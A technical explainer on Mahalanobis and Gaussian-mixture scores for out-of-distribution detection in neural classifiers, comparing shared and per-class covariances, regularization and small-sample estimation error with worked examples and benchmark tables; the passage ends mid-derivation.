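# Covariance, normalization and layer choice in Gaussian feature-density scores

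## What a Gaussian feature-density score is and which choices it leaves open

A Gaussian feature-density score measures how unusual an input is for a trained neural network. To build one, a developer runs the training inputs through the network, records the values at some layer, and fits one or more Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to them. A new input counts as unusual if its values have low probability density under the fitted distributions. The method requires no retraining and only one pass through the network per input.

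The network is usually a classifier, which takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. It works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input is that input's feature vector. In image networks, a layer produces a grid of values for each feature, and averaging over the grid (pooling) leaves one number per feature. The last hidden layer, also called the penultimate or pre-logit layer, produces the features used in the final classifying step.

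The classifier's probabilities are a poor guide to unfamiliarity because they sum to one over the classes it was built for. A network trained on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between "cat" and "dog" when someone shows it a fox, and it may well put 99% on one of them. A score computed from the feature vector does not have this constraint, so it can be large for every class at once. Researchers call inputs like the training data in-distribution (ID) and inputs unlike it out-of-distribution (OOD).

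### What happens to an unfamiliar input

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, name three responses to an input that the score rejects: calling in a human, moving the system to a safe state, and declining to predict. Another option is to go on predicting while relying less on the network. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, blend the network's predictive distribution $p_f(y|x)$ with a fallback $p_0(y|x)$ that the user chooses. In its basic form the blend is

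$$p(y|x) = T(x)\,p_f(y|x) + (1 - T(x))\,p_0(y|x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the quantity to predict, and $T(x)$ a weight between 0 and 1 that falls towards zero as the input's distance from the training data grows. The fallback is a separate ingredient because a score carries no information about what to predict instead. For a network that predicts a number, the default is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the network's predictions over the training set.

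Asking a person for help makes most sense when a mistake cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes a measure of distance between situations, and that what the agent learns in one situation applies less reliably to situations farther away. It does not provide this measure for a real network, and a feature-density score is only a candidate. Experimental results are less encouraging. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, including OOD detection, in 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell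 well short of the best achievable policy.

### Fitting the Gaussians and computing the score

Write $z = f(x)$ for the feature vector of input $x$, a column of $d$ numbers. The training set holds $N$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$; there are $C$ classes, and $N_c$ of the inputs belong to class $c$. Fitting begins with the mean feature vector of each class,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i),$$

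and goes on to a covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around those means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row, so each term is a $d \times d$ table of products. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features rise and fall together. This covariance is called shared because the same matrix is used for every class. It equals the average of the separate class covariances, weighted by class size.

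The Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the mean of class $c$ is

$$D_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),$$

with $\Sigma^{-1}$ the inverse of the covariance matrix. (Strictly this is a squared distance, but work on OOD detection usually drops the word.) The first of the two common scores is the distance to the nearest class mean,

$$s(x) = \min_c D_c(z),$$

and a detector flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

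Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced this shared-covariance score for trained classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes have the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its final step, because the only term quadratic in $z$ is the same for all classes and cancels. From this, Lee and colleagues argued that the features of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians. The inference is loose, because many other feature distributions fit the same final step. In their experiments, though, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own classification. The score is still widely used. *MahaVar* (2026) builds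 a new detector on it, and *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies it to anomalies in tissue images.

The second common score is the log density of the class mixture, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use with a separate covariance $\Sigma_c$ for each class:

$$\log q(z) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c), \qquad w_c = \frac{N_c}{N}.$$

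Here $\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$ is the Gaussian density at $z$. Its logarithm is $-\tfrac12 D_c(z) - \tfrac12\log|\Sigma_c| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$, where $D_c$ is now computed from $\Sigma_c$. The determinant $|\Sigma_c|$ measures the volume over which the class spreads. A low value of $\log q(z)$ marks an unfamiliar input.

How much the two scores differ depends on the covariance. With a shared matrix and equal class sizes, $-2\log q(z)$ equals the smallest Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, to within $2\log C$, which is 4.6 for ten classes. If the features were Gaussian, the distance from an ID input to its own class mean would average $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 512 and 32 for a 512-dimensional feature vector. 4.6 is small compared with that spread, so the two scores rank inputs almost identically. With per-class covariances, the determinant varies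 by class, and the rankings can differ more.

### Why directions of low variance weigh most

Take two features, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Put the class mean at the origin. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The points $A = (1, 1)$ and $B = (1, -1)$ are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, 1.41 each. Feature by feature they look equally normal too, one standard deviation out in both. Their Mahalanobis distances are

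$$D(A) = \frac{1 - 1.6 + 1}{0.36} = 1.11, \qquad D(B) = \frac{1 + 1.6 + 1}{0.36} = 10.$$

Under the fitted Gaussian, 57% of the class's members lie farther out than $A$, and only 0.7% lie farther out than $B$. The threshold that accepts 95% of the class is 5.99, so it accepts $A$ and flags $B$. The two features nearly always move together in the training data, but in $B$ they move in opposite directions.

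The general rule becomes visible when the distance is split along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. These are $d$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of unit length, along which the features are uncorrelated; the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along $u_j$. For a class mean $\mu$,

$$D(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad y_j = u_j^{\top}(z-\mu).$$

So the distance adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the variance in its direction. In the example, the direction $(1,1)$ has eigenvalue 1.8 and $(1,-1)$ has 0.2. Both points are at squared distance 2 from the mean, so the result is $2/1.8 = 1.11$ for $A$ and $2/0.2 = 10$ for $B$. Dividing each $y_j$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ is one way to whiten the features, which means giving them unit variance in every direction and no correlation. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance after that step.

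A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the score along a direction with variance 10, but adds 10 along a direction with variance 0.001. Averaged over the training data, each direction contributes exactly one to the score, whatever its variance. A network's features typically have a few directions of high variance and hundreds of low variance, so most of the score comes from directions in which the training data barely vary.

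Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested whether those directions account for the detection performance. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. The full distance over 512 directions reached 93.92%. The nine directions of highest variance, which held about 70% of the total variance, reached 88.09% by themselves, slightly below plain Euclidean distance at 89.33%. The other 503 directions reached 94.05%, about the same as the full distance.

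That result comes from one network and one pair of datasets. Some low-variance directions hold only noise, and *ReMaD* (2026) points out that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies this noise too, because it divides by the small variances. If an eigenvalue is zero, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the distance is undefined.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input, and how to measure detection

Covariate shift and semantic novelty are two ways an input can be unfamiliar. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the classes stay the same. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. Semantic novelty, also called semantic shift, occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from training, like the fox shown to the cat-and-dog network. Valdenegro-Toro's definition of covariate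 shift also allows new classes, but Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, keep the two apart. They use altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for covariate shift and classes held out from it for semantic novelty. They also note that many standard tests mix the two. For example, pictures from the scene collection Places differ from an ImageNet classifier's training data in both content and appearance.

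A good result on one kind of shift may not carry over to the other. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that the shared-covariance score beat other classifier-based detectors when the experimenters resampled brain recordings, shuffled their channels or changed the reference electrode. All three changes are covariate shifts, so the result doesn't show how well the score would detect a new class of recording.

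Near and far OOD describe how close the unfamiliar inputs lie to the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, different objects) as near and MNIST (handwritten digits) as far. Near inputs are harder to detect, so an average over both can hide a weak result on the near ones.

An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC summarizes all possible thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. Papers therefore often also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, where lower is better. The two metrics can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, Lee and colleagues' plain last-layer score has the AUROC of 93.92% given above but an FPR95 of 45.5%, so it accepts nearly half of the SVHN images.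 The classifier's highest class probability does worse, with an AUROC of 89.88% and an FPR95 of 67.5%. Lee and colleagues reached 99.14% and 3.6% by adding a small perturbation to each input and combining layers with learned weights, but they tuned these additions on sample images from the OOD dataset itself, which a developer will often not have.

### The choices a builder meets

The formulas leave five choices open, listed below in the order they come up. Each choice changes the numbers used in the later ones.

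1. The builder first picks a layer to read. Lee and colleagues scored several layers, and since then, according to Müller and Hein, the field has moved to the last hidden layer alone.
2. Next comes rescaling. Feature vectors can go into the fit as they are, or the builder can first divide each by its Euclidean length (unit-length normalization). On some networks Müller and Hein found that the distance rises with this length, so that an OOD input with a short feature vector passes as familiar.
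3. The covariance can be one shared matrix or a separate one per class. A third possibility is a single Gaussian over all the data with no classes, which is how *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error, sets up its Mahalanobis detector.
4. The estimated covariance often needs regularization, meaning a repair that makes it stable enough to invert. For $d = 1024$ it has 524,800 distinct entries, and a class with fewer than 1,024 examples cannot supply an invertible matrix by itself. A common repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix.
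5. Last is the threshold. Accepting 95% of ID inputs is a convention for comparing methods, and it can be a bad setting in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has the FPR95 of 45.5% from above. It catches about 55 of them and raises 495 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of the inputs it sends to a person are ordinary ones.

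## One covariance for all classes or one for each class

A model with a shared covariance represents every class as a cloud of points with the same size and shape but a different centre, while per-class covariances let the size and shape differ too. Statisticians have long compared the two models as classifiers. They call the shared version linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and the per-class version quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), because the boundaries between classes are flat in LDA and curved in QDA.

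QDA contains LDA as a special case, so with unlimited data it would never fit worse. With limited data, the number of quantities to estimate matters. Both models need $C$ means of $d$ numbers each, and a covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. The totals are

$$\text{LDA: } Cd + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{QDA: } Cd + C\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2} = C\,\frac{d(d+3)}{2}.$$

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 512 features, LDA estimates 136,448 numbers and QDA estimates 1,318,400. For the thousand classes of ImageNet and 768 features, the counts are about 1.06 million and 296 million. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training images. LDA uses all of them to estimate its one covariance matrix, while QDA has about 1,300 for each of its thousand matrices.

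### What a softmax classifier implies about its features

Lee and colleagues based their case for a shared covariance on softmax, the usual final step of a classifier. Softmax computes one linear score per class, exponentiates it and divides by the total:

$$p(c\,|\,z)=\frac{\exp(a_c^{\top}z+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(a_k^{\top}z+b_k)}.$$

LDA gives this formula, with $a_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and $b_c=\log w_c-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The quadratic term cancels under a shared covariance but not in QDA, where it contains $\Sigma_c^{-1}$, which differs by class.

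The reverse inference, from softmax to Gaussians with a shared covariance, fails. Take a single feature that counts something, and suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1 in class A and mean 9 in class B. If the classes are equally common, the log odds of B against A after a count of $z$ are

$$\log\frac{e^{-9}\,9^{z}/z!}{e^{-1}\,1^{z}/z!} = z\log 9 - 8.$$

This is linear in $z$, so a softmax classifier can reproduce the class probabilities exactly. But the feature is not Gaussian. Its variance is 1 in class A and 9 in class B, because a Poisson variable's variance equals its mean.

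Class probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities, so multiplying every class density by the same function of $z$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, apart from constants that $b_c$ absorbs. An OOD score depends on the density itself, including that common factor, and training the classifier gives no information about the factor. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the nearest class mean classifies about as well as the network, but this tests only which class is nearest, not how far from its mean an input of that class should lie. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a mixture with one component per class may be unable to give both the best class probabilities and the best density.

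Some small networks are counterexamples to the assumption that all classes share one covariance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two final outputs, which formed two clusters with clearly different covariances. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found the same with four digits and a last hidden layer of three features. Ahuja and colleagues add that the softmax argument could at most apply to the layer that feeds the softmax, although Lee and colleagues also applied their model to earlier layers.

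### What pooling does to a tight class and a wide one

A shared covariance can make the model accept outliers when the classes have different variances. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have one feature, with variances 1 and 9 and means far apart. The shared variance is the average, 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrower class, on the side away from the wider one, has a distance of $16/1 = 16$ under the class's own variance and $16/5 = 3.2$ under the shared one. The threshold that accepts 95% for one Gaussian feature is 3.84, so the shared model accepts an input four standard deviations from the mean of the only class near it.

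The shared variance causes the opposite error in the wide class. A member 5 units from the mean has a squared distance of 2.8 under the class's own variance but 5 under the shared one, so the detector flags it. Raising the threshold to 4.87 restores 95% overall acceptance, but the detector then rejects 10% of the wide class and accepts anything within 4.9 standard deviations of the tight class's mean.

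### Why separate covariances need the determinant

With separate covariances, the smallest Mahalanobis distance no longer identifies the class with the highest density. The log density also contains the determinant, so (leaving class sizes aside) the quantity to minimize over classes is

$$D_c(z)+\log|\Sigma_c|.$$

Ahuja and colleagues accordingly use the full log-likelihood for their separate Gaussians.

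Suppose the tight class has mean 0 and variance 1, and the wide class has mean 6 and variance 9. An input at 1.8 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3.24 from the tight class and 1.96 from the wide one, so it is closer to the wide class by distance alone. Adding $\log 9 = 2.20$ raises the wide class's total to 4.16. The tight class then has the lower total, which matches its density at that point being about 1.6 times as high.

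For OOD detection, the worse problem is that raw distance does not penalize broad classes. If a small third class contains such varied images that its fitted variance is 100, an input 15 units from its mean has a distance of only 2.25. That is below the threshold of 3.84, and the detector would accept everything within 19.6 units of the mean. One badly defined class can therefore make the whole detector accept unfamiliar inputs. Adding the log-determinant, 4.6, raises the input's score to 6.9. With the two original classes far apart again, the threshold that accepts 95% of their members is about 5.3, so the detector now flags the input.

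The determinant also has a drawback, because with that threshold the detector would reject about 40% of the third class's own members. The effect grows with dimension. If one class has nine times the variance of another in each of 512 directions, its determinant term is larger by $512\log 9 \approx 1{,}125$, while the distances within a class have a standard deviation of 32. Almost all the class members rejected by a single density threshold then come from the wide class. A builder can avoid this by using the density to choose the class and then comparing the input's distance with the distances of held-out members of that class.

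### The studies that favoured separate covariances

Ahuja and colleagues made separate covariances practical by reducing the number of features. They averaged neighbouring values, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to keep enough of the directions of largest variance to account for 99.5% of the total. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions. They compared a shared Gaussian, one Gaussian per class, and a mixture of several Gaussians per class, at three layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

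Over the six combinations of network and OOD dataset, separate Gaussians raised AUROC by an average of 1.4 points at the outermost layer and 7.3 points at the innermost. The largest gain, from 51.1% to 78.1%, was at the innermost layer of a DenseNet, a type of image network, with house numbers as OOD inputs. At the same network's outermost layer, the shared covariance scored 2 points higher. Mixtures gave no consistent further improvement. The evidence for separate covariances was weakest near the output, where most later detectors take their features.

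Ndiour and colleagues took the reduction further by applying PCA or a nonlinear variant, either to all classes together or to each class separately. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the outermost of their three layers had 512 features but varied in only 85 directions, and 29 of those held 99.5% of the variance. A covariance in 29 dimensions has 435 distinct entries, which are easy to estimate from 5,000 images per class. With PCA and separate Gaussians, AUROC at the outermost layer rose from 92.3% to 96.8% for a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it fell from 95.2% to 95.0%.

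These comparisons set the original shared-covariance method against a new one that changes both the dimension and the covariance, so they don't isolate the effect of either change. Ndiour and colleagues also tuned the reduction on an auxiliary set of OOD images. PCA discards the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found to be responsible for most of the detection performance. Ndiour and colleagues partly made up for this with an additional score that measures the size of the part of each feature vector that the reduction removes.

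### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues' Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) became the best-known method with separate covariances. It computes its mixture density from the output of the last convolutional layer. The network needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch differences between inputs. Together they are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

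The table gives AUROC in percent. Softmax entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The ensembles combine five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet, and the table shows the better of their two uncertainty scores. ImageNet-O contains images from outside the ImageNet classes, selected because classifiers confidently misclassify them.

| Training data and network | OOD inputs | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
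|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet, Wide-ResNet-50-2 | ImageNet-O | 50.4 | 63.2 | 58.0 |
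| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet-O | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.6 |

On CIFAR, one DDU network roughly matched an ensemble of five. On ImageNet-O, DDU beat the ensemble with the two networks that have residual connections, but its best AUROC, 63.2%, is poor. VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalization, performed close to chance. None of these comparisons includes a shared covariance on the same features, so they support DDU as a whole but don't show how much the separate covariances contribute.

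DDU uses high softmax entropy to identify ambiguous inputs, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and low density to identify unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this distinction by using each score to choose which images to label next, from a pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by density led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%.

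### Why most detectors still share

*Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reported that several groups had found class-dependent covariances beneficial. Later work mostly favored a single covariance shared by all classes. Müller and Hein (2025) observe that Gaussian mixtures have worked in small settings with changes to training, such as spectral normalization, but that nobody has yet adapted them successfully as add-on detectors for ImageNet-scale networks. Among recent designs, *MahaVar* uses one shared matrix for the last hidden layer, and *MM++* (2026), which combines several layers, fits one in each.

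A shortage of data explains much of this. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) measured covariances on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have very few images. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the variance is spread, was about 3.3 for per-class matrices and about 115.5 for a pooled matrix. The pooled matrix also used feature vectors rescaled to unit length, so pooling accounts for only part of the difference. A per-class matrix with so few effective directions gives very large weight to all the others, where the class had too few images to show any variation.

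A second reason is that a model that fits the ID features better does not necessarily detect OOD inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted the shared-covariance model to the features of an ImageNet network, then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The likelihood of held-out ID images fell, but the AUROC on a set of OOD images rose at every step. Showing that class covariances differ is therefore not enough to justify fitting separate ones.

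Sharing one covariance matrix also saves memory and makes it easier to add classes. With 768 features and four bytes per number, a full matrix takes up about 2.4 megabytes, so separate matrices for a thousand classes take up 2.4 gigabytes. When a new class arrives, Lee and colleagues compute its mean and use its covariance to update the shared matrix, so the new class's own matrix doesn't have to be usable by itself.

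### Regularized discriminant analysis

The choice need not be all or nothing. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, proposed estimates between LDA and QDA for problems with many dimensions and few samples. The basic step mixes each class's covariance with the shared one:

$$\Sigma_c(\alpha)=\alpha\,\Sigma_c+(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives LDA and $\alpha=1$ gives QDA. In the example with variances 1 and 9, $\alpha=0.5$ gives variances of 3 and 7. The input 4 units from the tight class then gets a distance of 5.3, compared with 3.2 under LDA and 16 under QDA, which puts it above 3.84.

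Mixing the per-class and pooled covariance matrices works because they have opposite faults. *Coupled regularized sample covariance matrix estimator for multiple classes* (2020) attributes the weakness of per-class matrices to their higher variance from sample to sample. The pooled matrix varies less but is wrong for any class whose covariance differs from the average. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2023) uses Friedman's mixture to add classes to a network over time. It notes that even a little mixing can remove severe instability, and reports gains where the class covariances differ substantially.

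If the shared matrix is unreliable, mixing with it won't help. Friedman therefore added a second step, which shrinks the result towards a multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2016) also uses this step. Such shrinkage can make a large difference. In *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties*, Chi and Lange (2013) classified wines from 13 chemical measurements with only 10 to 13 training samples for each of three classes, while QDA needs 104 numbers per class. Friedman's mixture without the second step classified 62.7% of the test samples correctly, compared with 85.9% for separate covariances whose extreme eigenvalues Chi and Lange had pulled towards the middle. On two other datasets with seven measurements each, Friedman's mixture was slightly ahead.

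These are all classification results. Friedman chose his two mixing weights by minimizing the estimated misclassification rate, which depends on the boundaries between classes. An OOD detector also depends on the outer edges of the classes, so a weight that is best for accuracy may not be best for detection.

### Hierarchical Bayesian covariances

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) used the data to determine how much covariance information the classes share. They first measured how far apart the covariance matrices of the thousand ImageNet classes were, using features from a vision transformer reduced to 128 dimensions. They then simulated the differences that sampling error alone would produce if all classes had the same matrix. The real differences were systematically larger. A class with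 above-average variance in one direction also tended to have it in most others.

Their model assumes that each class covariance is itself a random draw from a distribution centred on the shared matrix. A number $\nu_0$ sets how tightly the draws cluster around that centre. If the class mean is known, the expected covariance of class $c$ after seeing its $N_c$ images has Friedman's form, with

$$\alpha_c=\frac{N_c}{N_c+m}, \qquad m=\nu_0-d-1.$$

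The shared matrix has the same weight as $m$ additional images. With $m=500$, a class's own covariance gets a weight of 0.91 if the class has 5,000 images and 0.09 if it has 50. Linderman and colleagues choose $\nu_0$ by maximizing the likelihood of the training features, so the fit needs no OOD examples.

They compare three versions. The full model estimates a full covariance matrix for each class. The diagonal model estimates only each class's variances, after whitening the features and rotating them so that the average within-class covariance is diagonal. The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, because a class's variances tend to be high or low together.

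The baseline is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced. It is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. Linderman and colleagues prove that, with a shared covariance, their Bayesian score nearly reproduces this baseline when classes are large, equal in size and well separated. Any difference between the baseline and the other versions therefore comes mainly from how they treat the covariance.

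In simulations with two features, ten classes and 20 training points per class, the hierarchical models clearly beat the baseline when the class covariances differed strongly, and the full model gained most. Estimating a separate covariance for each class, with no sharing, did well only when each class had many more training points.

Results on real features were more mixed. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over near OOD datasets before the slash and over far OOD datasets after it.

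| Training data | Images per class | Features | Shared (relative distance) | Full | Diagonal | Coupled diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.8 / 92.4 | 90.6 / 93.5 | 89.1 / 90.9 | 88.3 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.2 / 83.0 | 79.2 / 81.2 | 79.2 / 82.9 | 78.1 / 79.3 |
| ImageNet | about 1,300 | 768 | 80.0 / 92.6 | 70.7 / 86.3 | 80.6 / 90.9 | 81.0 / 90.7 |

Full covariances improved results by roughly one point on CIFAR-10, where each class has about ten images per feature. They hurt on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet they lost more than nine points on near OOD inputs, even though the model could draw on the shared matrix. Linderman and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. They found that the full model stopped improving beyond about 128 dimensions, while the diagonal models kept improving. They also suspect that a single number, $\nu_0$, is too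 crude to control the sharing in hundreds of directions.

The coupled diagonal model has the best near-OOD result on ImageNet, one point above the baseline, but it loses nearly two points on far inputs. The gain also depends on whitening and rotating the features. On the raw features, the same model reached 79.5% on near inputs, just below the baseline. For comparison, switching from the plain shared-covariance distance to the relative distance raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 58.9% to 80.2%. A builder with limited time will often gain more from trying the relative distance than from refining the covariance.

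### A rule for choosing

The choice usually depends on the ratio of training images in the smallest class to $d$, the number of features left after any reduction, and on how much the class spreads differ. Builders can measure the difference in spread by fitting the shared covariance, averaging the squared Mahalanobis distances of each class's held-out images from their class mean, and dividing each average by $d$. The result is close to 1 for a class that the shared matrix suits; in the example with variances 1 and 9, the results would be 0.2 and 1.8. Rescaling feature vectors to unit length can change these spreads, so it is best to measure after any rescaling.

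- If every class falls between about 0.8 and 1.25, use the shared covariance. Separate matrices could still capture differences in shape, but the ImageNet results suggest that estimation error will usually outweigh the benefit.
- If the spreads differ more than that and the smallest class has at least ten images per feature, fit separate covariances, include the determinant, and keep them only if they beat the shared version on test inputs.
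- If the spreads differ but the smallest class has fewer than ten images per feature, start from the shared covariance and try a partial step away from it: Friedman's mixture with a small $\alpha$, or one scale factor per class.
- If any class has fewer images than features, rule out unregularized separate covariances, because that class's matrix has no inverse.

The figure of ten images per feature is a rough guide, based mainly on CIFAR-10, where full covariances helped at about that ratio, and ImageNet, where they failed at 1.7. The turning point could lie anywhere between the two and will vary with the network.

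## Estimating a covariance from too few samples

Even a shared covariance is only an estimate from a limited number of feature vectors. Its errors matter a great deal here because the Mahalanobis distance depends on the inverse. If the estimated variance in some direction is ten times too small, every squared deviation in that direction counts ten times too much. Write $\Sigma$ for the true covariance and $S$ for the estimate from $n$ feature vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with average $\bar z$:

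$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}.$$

### How many directions the samples can cover

The rank of $S$ is the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. Two points lie on a line, so their covariance has rank 1, however many features there are. In general, $n$ samples give a rank of at most $n-1$, because the deviations $z_i-\bar z$ add up to zero and each is therefore minus the sum of the others. If $n-1$ is less than $d$, some direction is perpendicular to every deviation. The estimated variance in that direction is exactly zero, so $S$ has no inverse.

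This limit affects standard benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features. Each class covariance therefore has rank at most 499 and no variance in at least 141 directions. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each class covariance has no variance in at least about 750 directions. DDU fits a separate covariance to each class in both settings, so its results there depend on some correction that makes these covariances invertible.

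Pooling the classes supplies enough samples when the training set is large. Estimating each class mean uses up one dimension, so the sample size limits the rank of the pooled matrix to $N-C$. This limit is 49,900 for CIFAR-100 and about 1.28 million for ImageNet, far above the number of features. The matrix may still have no inverse, because a feature that is zero for every training image contributes a zero eigenvalue whatever the sample size. Pooling also fails when the whole training set is small, such as five sentences for each of a dozen classes.

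### Why an invertible estimate can still be wrong

Suppose a network has $d = 512$ features, the true variance is 1 in every direction, and a developer estimates the covariance from $n = 1{,}000$ samples. The true eigenvalues are all 1, but the estimated ones are spread out. Chi and Lange describe this spread using the Marchenko-Pastur law. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the estimated eigenvalues range from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. Here $d/n$ is 0.512 and its square root is 0.716, so they range from about 0.08 to 2.94.

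The eigenvalues are spread out because the eigenvectors are chosen to fit the samples. The last eigenvector is the direction in which these 1,000 samples happen to vary least. The distance multiplies squared deviations along it by about 12, when the correct factor is 1. Numerical software gives no warning, because the largest eigenvalue is only 36 times the smallest.

The table applies the same law to some common cases, again assuming every true variance is 1. The last column shows how many times larger the average distance is on new data than on the fitting data, ignoring errors in the means.

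| Covariance | Samples | Features | Range of estimated eigenvalues | $n/(n-d-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 512 | 0.08 to 2.94 | 2.05 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 5,000 | 640 | 0.41 to 1.84 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-100, pooled | 50,000 | 640 | 0.79 to 1.24 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet, pooled | 1.28 million | 2,048 | 0.92 to 1.08 | 1.00 |

Real features have very unequal variances, but a similar relative distortion occurs within any large group of directions whose variances are alike.

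### Distances on new data

The factor in the last column follows from two short calculations. Assume that the true mean is zero and known, so that $S$ is the average of $z_iz_i^{\top}$. The average squared distance over the fitting data is then

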